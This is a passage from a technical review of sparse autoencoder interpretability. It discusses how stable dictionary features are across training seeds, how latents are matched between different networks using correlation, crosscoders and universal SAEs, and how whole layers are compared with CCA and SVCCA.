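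The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues may have the same problem. The paper shows three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With thousands of latents in each SAE, this would be very unlikely unless the runs shared their starting weights. If they did, the figures of 29% and 47% are probably higher than independent seeds would give. Comparing published dictionaries therefore requires knowing how they were initialised.

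### Feature splitting and the same subspace

A match can fail even when the other SAE can represent the feature. Larger SAEs often split a latent of a smaller one into several more specific latents, and two SAEs of equal size can split things differently. Suppose the first SAE has one latent for legal citations, while the second has separate latents for American and British ones, with perpendicular decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first SAE's decoder vector is their sum, rescaled to length 1, it is (0.707, 0.707). Its cosine with each is 0.707, which just passes. If the second SAE also has a perpendicular latent for Canadian citations, and the first SAE's vector is the rescaled sum of all three, its cosine with each is 1/√3, or about 0.577, and the match fails. The second SAE can still reconstruct that vector exactly by using all three latents equally.

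A whole group of latents can fail in this way. Let three latents in one SAE point along the axes of a three-dimensional subspace, and three latents in another SAE point along

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

These are also perpendicular to each other and span the same subspace. But no vector in one set has a cosine above 0.667 with any vector in the other, so the two SAEs share no features under the 0.7 rule.

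Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability is of this kind. The decoder vectors of the unstable latents had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively occupies, of 59–65% of the full 768 dimensions, against about 80% for stable latents. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of the other SAEs.

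To check that this mechanism can produce instability, they created artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in arbitrary directions and the other twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the first eighty almost perfectly. Latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently.

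The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. A subspace with 60% of the dimensions isn't very specific, since a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside it. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their results don't show that every unstable latent arises this way.

They also found that the unstable latents matter less to the model. Unstable latents are active less often, so the researchers masked four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fairer. Masking the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and on next-token predictions. Unstable latents were also more likely to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions but only 11% of those for stable latents.

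### Massive activations

The most important latents seem to be an exception. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked latents by how much zeroing each one in the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss. It counted two latents as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Instability matters most in the top-ranked latents because researchers often use such rankings to decide which latents to study.

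The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values that many transformers produce in a few dimensions on certain tokens. They can be so large that the first principal component accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. An SAE has to reconstruct this component accurately to get a low loss, but it can do so in many ways. If the component is (1, 0), one latent with that direction and an activation of 1 is enough. Two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and activations of 0.625 each work equally well, because their second coordinates cancel. SAEs trained from different seeds learn different sets of these partly aligned latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles.

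The cancellation also explains why tiles look so important. Removing one leaves the sideways parts of the others unbalanced, which causes most of the increase in loss. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution, the loss rose by 88–100% as much as when they removed the whole contribution. Tiles are only about 1% of the living latents, which may be why Gerasimov and colleagues found so little effect when they masked random samples of unstable latents.

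An L1 penalty gives the single latent a lower loss than the pair, because its total activation is 1 rather than 1.25. TopK only limits the number of active latents, so it favors neither option as long as both fit within its limit. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. So at least for these latents, stability doesn't require worse reconstruction.

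Another remedy is to subtract the first principal component before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that matched from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but the share across the whole dictionary remained between 44% and 68%. Massive activations can therefore explain why the top of the ranking is unstable, but not most of the disagreement between seeds. Another possible cause is a lack of data, since these SAEs were trained on only 5 million different tokens.

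The first principal component also inflates reconstruction scores. One set of SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component, where nearly all the features of interest would be.

### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Two latents with matching decoder vectors may be active on different inputs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can use the same decoder vectors and reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) can write the point (1, 1) exactly with two latents, either as the sum of the first two directions or as 1/1.4 (about 0.714) times the sum of the last two. Two SAEs that encode the point in these different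 ways have no active latents in common on this input, but comparing their decoders would show perfect agreement. Nelson and colleagues also proved that the choice of active latents becomes nearly unique if latents that occur together have nearly perpendicular decoder vectors.

The obvious way to find out whether a match means anything for the network is to remove each latent in turn and compare the results. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and found their partners in the other four by one-to-one matching on decoder vectors. Li then subtracted a latent's contribution from the layer, ran the rest of the model, recorded how the output changed, and repeated this with the partner. Writing δ for the first change and δ′ for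 the second, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over 500 images that neither SAE had trained on. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs tested | Both cosines above 0.7 | Same effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 2,560 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
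| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 2,560 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,560 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners or used SAEs whose decoder vectors stayed random, so these results are far above chance. In these three settings, every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with high cosines failed, including 208 of the 512 in layer 6 of DINOv2. So the 0.7 rule is good at rejecting pairs with different effects, but overestimates how many latents are interchangeable.

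We can see why by computing the same error at the layer where the SAEs sit. There it equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine of the two latents' activations over all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given c and ρ, the lowest possible value is 1 − (cρ)². To get this down to 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.866. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.75 can't manage that, even if both latents are active on exactly the same tokens. The citation latent that scraped through the 0.7 rule with a cosine of 0.707 would have an error of at least 0.5. This formula, with a cutoff of 0.25, correctly predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of the pairs, so auditors could screen matches without running the rest of the model each time.

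Li's results count against the idea that unmatched latents are usually the same features divided up differently. If they were, a combination of latents in the second SAE should be able to replace the missing one. Li tried this both by adding latents one at a time, up to eight, and by fitting a weighted sum of all of them. Among pairs where at least one cosine was 0.7 or lower, the weighted sum passed in at most 11 cases per setting, out of 544 to 2,048. A shared subspace guarantees that the directions are available, but not that the second SAE's latents will be active on the right inputs, which a replacement needs.

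This may not generalise far, because the SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images (about a million tokens), and those for layer 6 of DINOv2 were hardly sparse, using an average of 552 latents per token. The SAEs were ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which are supposed to be stable, yet only a fifth of the sampled pairs in layer 6 had high cosines. We don't know how matched latents in a well-trained SAE for a large language model would do on the same test.

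### One decomposition among many, or a structure resolved badly?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and shouldn't be taken as a list of the features the model really uses. On this view, there are many equally good ways to divide up the activations, and the random seed determines which one an SAE learns. The main alternative is that the network has a definite set of features, and current SAEs are bad at finding it.

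Choi and colleagues make the best case that some of the disagreement between seeds comes from how SAEs find features. A normal SAE computes which latents are active in a single step, by multiplying the activations by the encoder matrix. They replaced this step with an optimisation procedure that searches for the best sparse combination of latents for each input separately. In four vision and language settings, dictionaries from different seeds were 17.6% more similar than the average for six ordinary types of SAE, and the activations of matched latents were 35.9% more similar. If seeds disagreed only because the network has no definite features, we wouldn't expect a better search to increase agreement this much.

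The method also recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 versions of an artificial dataset, including versions where ordinary SAEs failed badly. Across methods and versions, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary. But this data was built from a known dictionary, and whether real activations have a true dictionary is disputed. Agreement alone can't settle this, because SAEs that start from the same seed also agree more without being any closer to the truth.

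Song and colleagues show that agreement can also understate how well SAEs recover the true features. When they gave SAEs 160 latents for artificial data with 80 true features, the dictionaries recovered the features well (an average cosine of 0.95) but agreed less with each other (0.77), because the near-duplicate latents differed between seeds. With 80 latents for 800 features, both scores were low (0.75 and 0.60). Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it is hard to tell which of these problems a real SAE has. Song and colleagues also give conditions under which TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents. These include near-zero reconstruction error and sufficiently varied data, and the 33% error for Qwen suggests that real SAEs can be far from meeting them.

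A control by Gerasimov and colleagues is more informative about real networks. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the stable latents almost disappeared. The latents that recur in the trained GPT-2 must therefore reflect something the network learned, not just how SAEs work. Automatic descriptions didn't help distinguish the two networks, because latents from the random network could still get high scores.

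The two readings are probably each right about different latents. Around half of the latents in a reasonable TopK SAE for GPT-2 recur almost every time, so it would be odd to call them arbitrary. Some of the others would probably recur too with more data, an L1 penalty or a better encoder. But the rest may not recur reliably however well the SAE is trained, because the network's own structure doesn't single out any directions for them. For example, the disc formed by networks that do modular addition lies in a well-defined plane, but no pair of axes within that plane is special, so any choice of single directions for a dictionary is arbitrary.

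When comparing networks, it is sensible to train several SAEs on each one, use only the latents that recur, and report the same-network match rate next to the cross-network one. This works less well for rare features, which are the least likely to recur. Failing to find a latent for deception in one SAE is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent deception, since an SAE trained with another seed might have such a latent. A single dictionary can't provide the complete list of features that some audits need, and the results from nine seeds on Pythia-160M suggest that nine dictionaries may not provide it either.

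## Matching dictionary features between different networks

The cosine between decoder vectors can be used to compare two SAEs for one network, but different networks often have layers of different widths. A decoder vector has 2,304 numbers for Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 for Gemma-2-9B, so the cosine between them isn't defined.

Even if two networks have the same width, we can't use the cosine between their feature directions to tell whether the features match. Suppose we copy a network, rotate the copy's residual stream by 90 degrees in some plane, and adjust the surrounding weights to cancel the rotation. A feature that points along (1, 0) in that plane in the original points along (0, 1) in the copy, so the cosine between the two directions is 0 even though they represent the same feature.

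Researchers avoid the problem either by running both networks on the same text and correlating the latents' activations, as the studies of neurons did, or by training a single dictionary on both networks at once.

### Comparing a transformer with a Mamba model

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) correlated latents between two language models with different architectures, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Mamba carries a running summary of the text, called its state, from each token to the next, instead of using attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens. Both models were trained on the Pile. They also split text into the same tokens, so their activations can be compared token by token.

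They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer, which gave 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They then ran a million tokens through both models and used semi-matching, finding each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any of the 589,824 latents across Mamba's layers.

The best correlations averaged 0.681, compared with less than 0.2 when a random SAE of the same size and sparsity replaced Mamba's. The same search, repeated to estimate a ceiling, gave 0.725 in a Pythia model trained from another seed and 0.806 in a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

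Retraining the SAEs therefore accounts for most of the gap between 0.681 and a perfect score, lowering the score by 0.194 even when the network stays the same. Retraining the network lowers it by a further 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only 0.044 more. The last figure may be slightly too low, because Mamba has twice as many layers to search as Pythia. Still, the effect of switching to Mamba is also small for most individual latents. For more than 60% of them, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation in the other Pythia model.

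The scores themselves depend a lot on the set-up:

| Setting | Mamba | Another Pythia | Another SAE seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Twice as many latents | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| L1 penalty doubled | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| Text from OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

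The score for Mamba ranges from 0.64 to 0.79, but the gap between its score and that of another Pythia model stays between 0.02 and 0.055, which makes the gap more useful. The table also shows that Wang and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives 0.74 as its main result because it used OpenWebText.

Like any semi-matching, the measure is not symmetric, so evidence that most of one model's features exist in a second model is not evidence that most of the second model's features exist in the first. Starting from Mamba instead of Pythia raises the average from 0.68 to 0.74. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simple features, which match well and take up a larger share of Mamba's layers. Mamba's first seven layers mostly match Pythia's first three. With RWKV-169M, a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network, the average is 0.61 starting from Pythia but 0.49 starting from RWKV.

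### Simple features and complex ones

More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a latent in Mamba. Wang and colleagues inspected the pairs and found that correlations near 1 mostly belonged to very simple latents, such as those for a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. A pair of latents for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. For a Pythia latent that represented certain kinds of intellectual works, the best match in Mamba was a latent for long words connected with books, videos and events, and the correlation was only 0.355. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the complexity of the latents, and simpler latents tended to have better matches in both Mamba and the other Pythia model.

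A complex latent can get a low score even when the other network has the same feature. Suppose each network has a latent for legal text, and the two latents are active on exactly the same tokens. The first has an activation of 3 on contracts and 1 on statutes, while the second has 1 on contracts and 3 on statutes. If both kinds of text are rare and equally common, the correlation is only 0.6. Because of this problem, Wang and colleagues couldn't identify a single feature as specific to one architecture.

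High scores for simple latents are also weaker evidence of shared learning than they seem. Any language model has to represent the current token, and this may not even require training. Lan and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also produce interpretable latents, mostly for single tokens. The random baseline in the Mamba study replaces the SAE but not the network, so it can't rule out matches that arise without training the network. An SAE trained on a Mamba with random weights would be a stricter baseline.

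Wang and colleagues also compared the circuits that Transformers and Mamba use for induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B ... A". In Transformers, one attention head copies information about the previous token and another looks it up. To find out how Mamba does it, they replaced parts of its internal state with values from a slightly different text and checked for a drop in the prediction of B. The important step was in layer 17, where a component that mixes neighbouring tokens combines A and B and writes them into the state. They consider Mamba's algorithm the same as the Transformers' but implemented differently, which fits weak universality.

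One odd difference is that Mamba writes the information one token late, at the token after B. We don't know whether a similar delay occurs in the residual stream. If it does, two latents for the same feature could be active one token apart, and correlating them token by token would miss the match.

### Why latents match better than neurons

When Wang and colleagues matched neurons instead of latents, the average best correlation was only 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline. The correlation was low partly because Mamba has no real equivalent of Pythia's neurons, so they had to use the closest component in its blocks. Superposition probably also lowered it, since Longon and colleagues showed that a neuron carrying one feature correlates poorly with a neuron that mixes it with others.

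Two networks can score badly on one-to-one neuron matching even if they represent nearly all the same features and mix them to the same degree. Suppose the first network's neurons carry features 1 and 2, features 3 and 4, and so on, while the second network's carry 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. The best match for each neuron shares only one of its two features, so the correlation is 0.5. Longon and colleagues proved that if the features are sparse enough and an exact method recovers them from both networks, matching the recovered features one-to-one gives a perfect score.

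Real SAEs make errors. Longon and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one image classifier's activations from another's. The first network's SAE latents generally predicted the second network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting latents from latents usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons. Longon and colleagues suggest that the errors of the two SAEs add up. Matching latents to latents also relies on two SAEs, so it may understate how much two networks share, even though it works much better than matching neurons.

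### The arrangement of matched latents

Correlation looks at each pair of latents separately. Lan and colleagues asked whether the matched latents are also arranged in similar ways, for example whether the latents for different months are close together in both networks. Their method has five steps:

1. Run both networks on the same text and pair each latent with its most correlated partner.
2. Discard pairs that fail certain filters.
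3. Put the decoder vectors into two matrices, so that the two members of each pair are in the same row.
4. Score the similarity of the matrices.
5. Shuffle the pairs and score them again to get a null baseline.

They used two scores for the fourth step. SVCCA finds the directions in the two matrices that correlate best. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two latents within each dictionary, then measures how similarly the two lists of distances are ranked. Suppose that in one network the distances are 0.5 between "Monday" and "Tuesday", 1.3 between "Monday" and "rain", and 1.4 between "Tuesday" and "rain". If the corresponding distances in the other network are 0.7, 1.2 and 1.5, the ranking is the same and RSA gives 1. Neither score requires the two networks to have the same axes or width.

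Middle layers were the most similar. SVCCA was 0.70 between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. For Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, similarity was highest between layers 1 to 3 of the smaller model and layers 4 to 7 of the larger one. Early and late layers scored lower, and layer 0 was never significantly better than chance. SVCCA was 0.3 for Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B, which were compared only at layer 25 of 32.

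RSA scores were much lower, at 0.195 for the same two Gemma layers, though still far above the shuffled value of 0.0004. This is probably because SVCCA can remain high when one set of vectors is a stretched or sheared version of the other, while stretching changes the distances that RSA depends on. So the two dictionaries seem to differ by more than a rotation.

Lan and colleagues then looked at groups of latents whose most activating tokens included words from a list, such as words for emotions. The table gives SVCCA scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B:

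| Group | Pythia pairs | Score | Shuffled | Gemma pairs | Score | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

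All of these are significant except countries in Gemma (p = 0.07). The names of the groups are a little misleading. In the emotions group, "free" and "pain" tied as the most common word among the 24 latents from Pythia-70m, and "kind" was also on the list. The group is more a collection of words than a set of emotional concepts. It is also unclear whether the high scores have anything to do with concepts. Lan and colleagues suggest comparing each group with an equal number of well-correlated pairs on unrelated subjects, but they left this for future work.

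### How much the filters matter

Lan and colleagues filtered out pairs whose most activating tokens included punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. For the layers in the table, it left 4,796 of 32,768 in Pythia and 3,553 of 16,384 in Gemma.

The punctuation filter raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94 for two SAEs with different seeds, both trained on a one-layer model of children's stories. Filtering out seven randomly chosen tokens instead changed nothing. Removing many-to-one pairs had a less consistent effect. It raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35 between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, but most of the other scores changed only slightly, and a few fell.

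The punctuation filter has a reasonable rationale. Transformers often gather information about the preceding words at a punctuation mark, so one latent may be active on an exclamation mark after a name and another on an exclamation mark after a word about food. A small sample could pair these latents even though they carry different information. But with the filter, the result applies only to latents with clear verbal triggers. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it shows only that the pairing matters among the selected latents, and the similarity of the other 80% remains unknown.

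The samples were also small, at 30,000 tokens for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma. Tripling the Pythia sample gave similar scores, so the overall result is probably stable. Small samples are a more serious problem for individual pairs, because a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would be active only two or three times in the Gemma sample, too few for a reliable match.

The quality of the SAEs matters at least as much as the choice of network. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on each layer of Pythia-70m, using only 100 million tokens. The average SVCCA between the two SAEs for the same layer was 0.376, well below the 0.70 between two different Gemma models with better SAEs. They also found very little similarity between SAEs for the real Pythia-70m and SAEs for a version with random weights, which suggests that the scores reflect something the networks learned.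 However, this test is not very sensitive, because only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and with such lightly trained SAEs only 2–4% passed even between trained networks.

Lan and colleagues claim only weak universality, meaning that some groups of features have similar relations to each other in different models, even if the individual features differ. They don't argue for the strong version, which they associate with SAEs finding the same "true features" in every model. They accept that many latents are idiosyncratic and that they can't tell how much of this is due to the SAEs. Limiting the claim this way seems about right, because the method measures only a selected fifth of each dictionary.

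### Crosscoders

Instead of matching two dictionaries afterwards, we can train one dictionary on both networks. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which can do this. Let a and b be the two networks' activation vectors for the same token. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(E₁a + E₂b)

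â = D₁f and b̂ = D₂f

Each network has its own encoder matrix (E₁ or E₂) and its own decoder matrix (D₁ or D₂), but there is only one list of latent activations, f. Latent i therefore has two decoder vectors, one for each network. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

where d₁ᵢ and d₂ᵢ are the two decoder vectors of latent i. The last term penalises the length of each decoder vector whenever the latent is active. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the second network, the penalty should shrink its first decoder vector to zero. So two decoder vectors of similar length mean that the latent is shared, and one with a length near zero means that it is exclusive to the other network.

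To study fine-tuning, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make it. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model, and the other 99% or so were shared. The directions of the two models' decoder vectors can be compared because a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and so keeps roughly the same axes. For nearly all the shared latents, the two vectors pointed in similar directions. For a few thousand, the directions were unrelated or even opposed, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

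This is close to what an auditor would want, since the list has a few thousand new features instead of a million. But most of the exclusive latents weren't easy to interpret, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the results as very preliminary.

They also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, and grouped the layers by which latents they shared. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The middle layers of the smallest model grouped separately from those of the two larger models, which suggests that new features appear there as models grow. This seems to conflict with the finding that middle layers are the most similar. The results may differ because they computed SVCCA only on latents that passed the filters, but included all latents in the crosscoder analysis.

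### Shared latents that look exclusive

A decoder vector can also shrink to zero when the feature is present in both networks. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty can cause this.

They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If the crosscoder reconstructs the base model's part with strength c, this part of the loss is (0.3 − c)² + λc. It is lowest at c = 0.3 − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the base model's part shrinks to zero, while the chat model's part only shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the feature at 30% of the strength.

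The second is latent decoupling, where different latents represent the same feature in the two models. A shared latent with an activation of 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has an L1 penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two exclusive latents, one per model, that are active on the same tokens also have a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Because the penalties are equal, the crosscoder can split one shared feature into two exclusive latents.

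To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take each latent that looks exclusive to the chat model and calculate how well it explains the base model's activations anyway. For latent j, with activation f and chat decoder vector d, they find the multiplier β that minimises

Σ‖βfd − h‖²

where h is the base model's activation vector and the sum runs over tokens. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.3. Repeating the calculation on the part of h that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct detects shrinkage, and repeating it on the part that it does reconstruct detects decoupling.

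They applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. An L1 crosscoder gave 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, and most of them had at least one of the two problems. Some pointed in the same direction as a latent that looked exclusive to the base model.

The proposed fix replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. This removes the direct pressure on decoder lengths, which addresses shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive latents use two of the limited active slots, while one shared latent would use only one. The BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer exclusive latents in total but more that passed the test, including latents for false information, personal questions and several refusal triggers.

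The crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet used an L1 penalty, so its count of exclusive latents is probably too high. That might also explain why so many of them were hard to interpret, since Minder and colleagues found that relatively few of the apparently exclusive latents in their L1 crosscoder were interpretable.

BatchTopK may not fix everything. Wang and colleagues warn that a crosscoder could also split a complex feature because the two networks respond most strongly to different examples of it. In the legal example, one shared activation can't be 3 on contracts for one network and 1 for the other, so the crosscoder might do better with separate latents.

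### Universal SAEs

A crosscoder computes its latents from both networks together. A latent can therefore count as shared even if we couldn't work out its activation from either network alone. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, used a stricter design, which also works for more than two networks. Each network again has its own encoder and decoder. At each training step:

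1. The procedure picks one network at random.
2. That network's encoder turns its activations into a list of latent activations, keeping only the k largest.
3. Every network's decoder uses this list to reconstruct that network's own activations for the same inputs.
4. The loss adds up all the reconstruction errors.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal SAE on the final layers of three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify images. A latent in this SAE does well only if one model's activations are enough to predict something in the others. The shared latents ranged from colours and curves to parts of animals and crowds of faces. More universal latents tended to matter more for reconstructing the activations. They also found signs that DINOv2 has some features the other two lack.

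Because all three models share the same latents, we can choose one latent and, for each model, generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible. If the images look different, the models probably have different versions of the concept, which a correlation on ordinary photos might not reveal.

The universal SAE also found shared features that separate SAEs had missed, which is an advantage if those features are really in the networks. But the training objective rewards latents that work for every network, so training tends to find common features and neglect the rest. The fraction of shared latents in such a dictionary is therefore not an estimate of the fraction of features that the networks share.

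### What a matched pair establishes

A high correlation between two latents from separate SAEs means that they were active on much the same tokens in the sample. This is useful evidence when building a monitor that only has to recognise a certain kind of text, as long as the sample resembles the text the monitor will process. Two latents could be active on the same tokens in ordinary web text and still respond differently to a jailbreak attempt.

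As with neurons, matching latents by their activations does not test whether they have the same effects. Li's ablations showed that these effects can differ even between closely matched latents for the same network.

Matching can't compare features that neither dictionary contains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way to find these, and that they may differ between models more than the features that SAEs capture. Two SAEs trained on similar text are likely to miss similar features. Even if 90% of one model's latents had good matches in another, we couldn't assume that 90% of the first model's features did.

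## Comparing whole layers with SVCCA and CKA

Whole-layer scores compare two representation matrices directly, without a dictionary, so they include features that an SAE would miss. But they reduce hundreds or thousands of directions to a single number, usually between 0 and 1. The scores differ mainly in how much weight they give each direction.

Let X and Y be the representation matrices of two layers for the same n inputs, with p₁ and p₂ columns, where p₁ ≤ p₂. Before computing any of the scores, we centre both matrices by subtracting each neuron's average activation from its column.

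### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) extends the Pearson correlation from pairs of neurons to pairs of layers:

1. Find a weighted sum of the first layer's neurons, Xw, and a weighted sum of the second layer's neurons, Yv, that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. Their correlation is ρ₁, the first canonical correlation.
2. Find the next best pair of sums, with the restriction that each must be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer. This gives ρ₂.
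3. Continue until the smaller layer runs out of directions, which gives p₁ correlations in total.

The canonical correlations can be computed without a search. Rescaling each layer so that all its directions have equal variance gives Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Q_Y = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2). The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X, which standard software computes in one step. The similarity score is either the mean of the correlations or the mean of their squares.

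Suppose one network has a cat neuron and a car neuron. The other has two cat neurons, one that works only on photos with a car and one that works only on photos without a car. For four photos, the centred activations are:

| Photo | Cat | Car | Cat, if there is a car | Cat, if there is no car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Cat | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Car | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
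| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The first network's cat neuron has a correlation of only 0.71 with each neuron in the second network. But the sum of the second network's neurons is exactly twice the cat neuron, so ρ₁ is 1. The first network's car neuron and the difference between the second network's two cat neurons are uncorrelated, so ρ₂ is 0. The mean is 0.5, which seems right for two layers that share one of their two dimensions.

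### Dropping the low-variance directions

CCA gives every direction equal weight, even those that are mostly noise. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, illustrate the problem with a layer of 50 dimensions and two layers of 200, both of which contain the first layer's 50. The remaining 150 dimensions are noise in one of the larger layers and carry useful information in the other. CCA gives exactly the same correlations whichever of the two is compared with the small layer.

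Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) addresses this by first reducing each layer to its largest principal components, keeping just enough to account for 99% of the variance. It then applies CCA to these components and averages the correlations. If the noise has little variance, the noisy layer shrinks to about 50 dimensions and the other stays at 200.

This assumes that directions with little variance don't matter, which is risky for auditing. A feature with an activation of 5 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a variance of only 0.0025, so the first step could easily remove it.

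Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA for several purposes, mostly with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes:

- To find out how many directions a layer needs, they compared two seeds and projected a layer of 512 neurons onto its top SVCCA directions. With 25 directions, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512.
- To study training, they compared each layer at different times with its final state. Layers near the input settled first. This led them to stop updating the lower layers partway through training, which saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.
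- To see where a network recognises each class, they compared its layers with its output for that class. Fire trucks became recognisable in earlier layers than dog breeds did, and similar breeds had almost identical curves.
- They also compared separately trained networks. The first and last layers were similar across seeds, but the middle layers differed.

The first of these experiments is the most interesting for universality, because it suggests that the directions two networks share are the ones they rely on. However, Raghu and colleagues compared the SVCCA directions with random neurons and the most active neurons, not with the top principal components. The 25 directions might work well because they have high variance rather than because another network shares them.

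### Weighting the correlations

We can give directions different weights instead of dropping some of them. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), Morcos, Raghu and Bengio noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer during training and the same layer at the end were still changing long after the network's performance had stopped improving. They concluded that these directions were probably noise, and that a plain average of the correlations therefore underestimates similarity.

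Their projection-weighted CCA takes each of the first layer's canonical sums Xwᵢ, rescales it to length 1, and calls the result hᵢ. Its weight is

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

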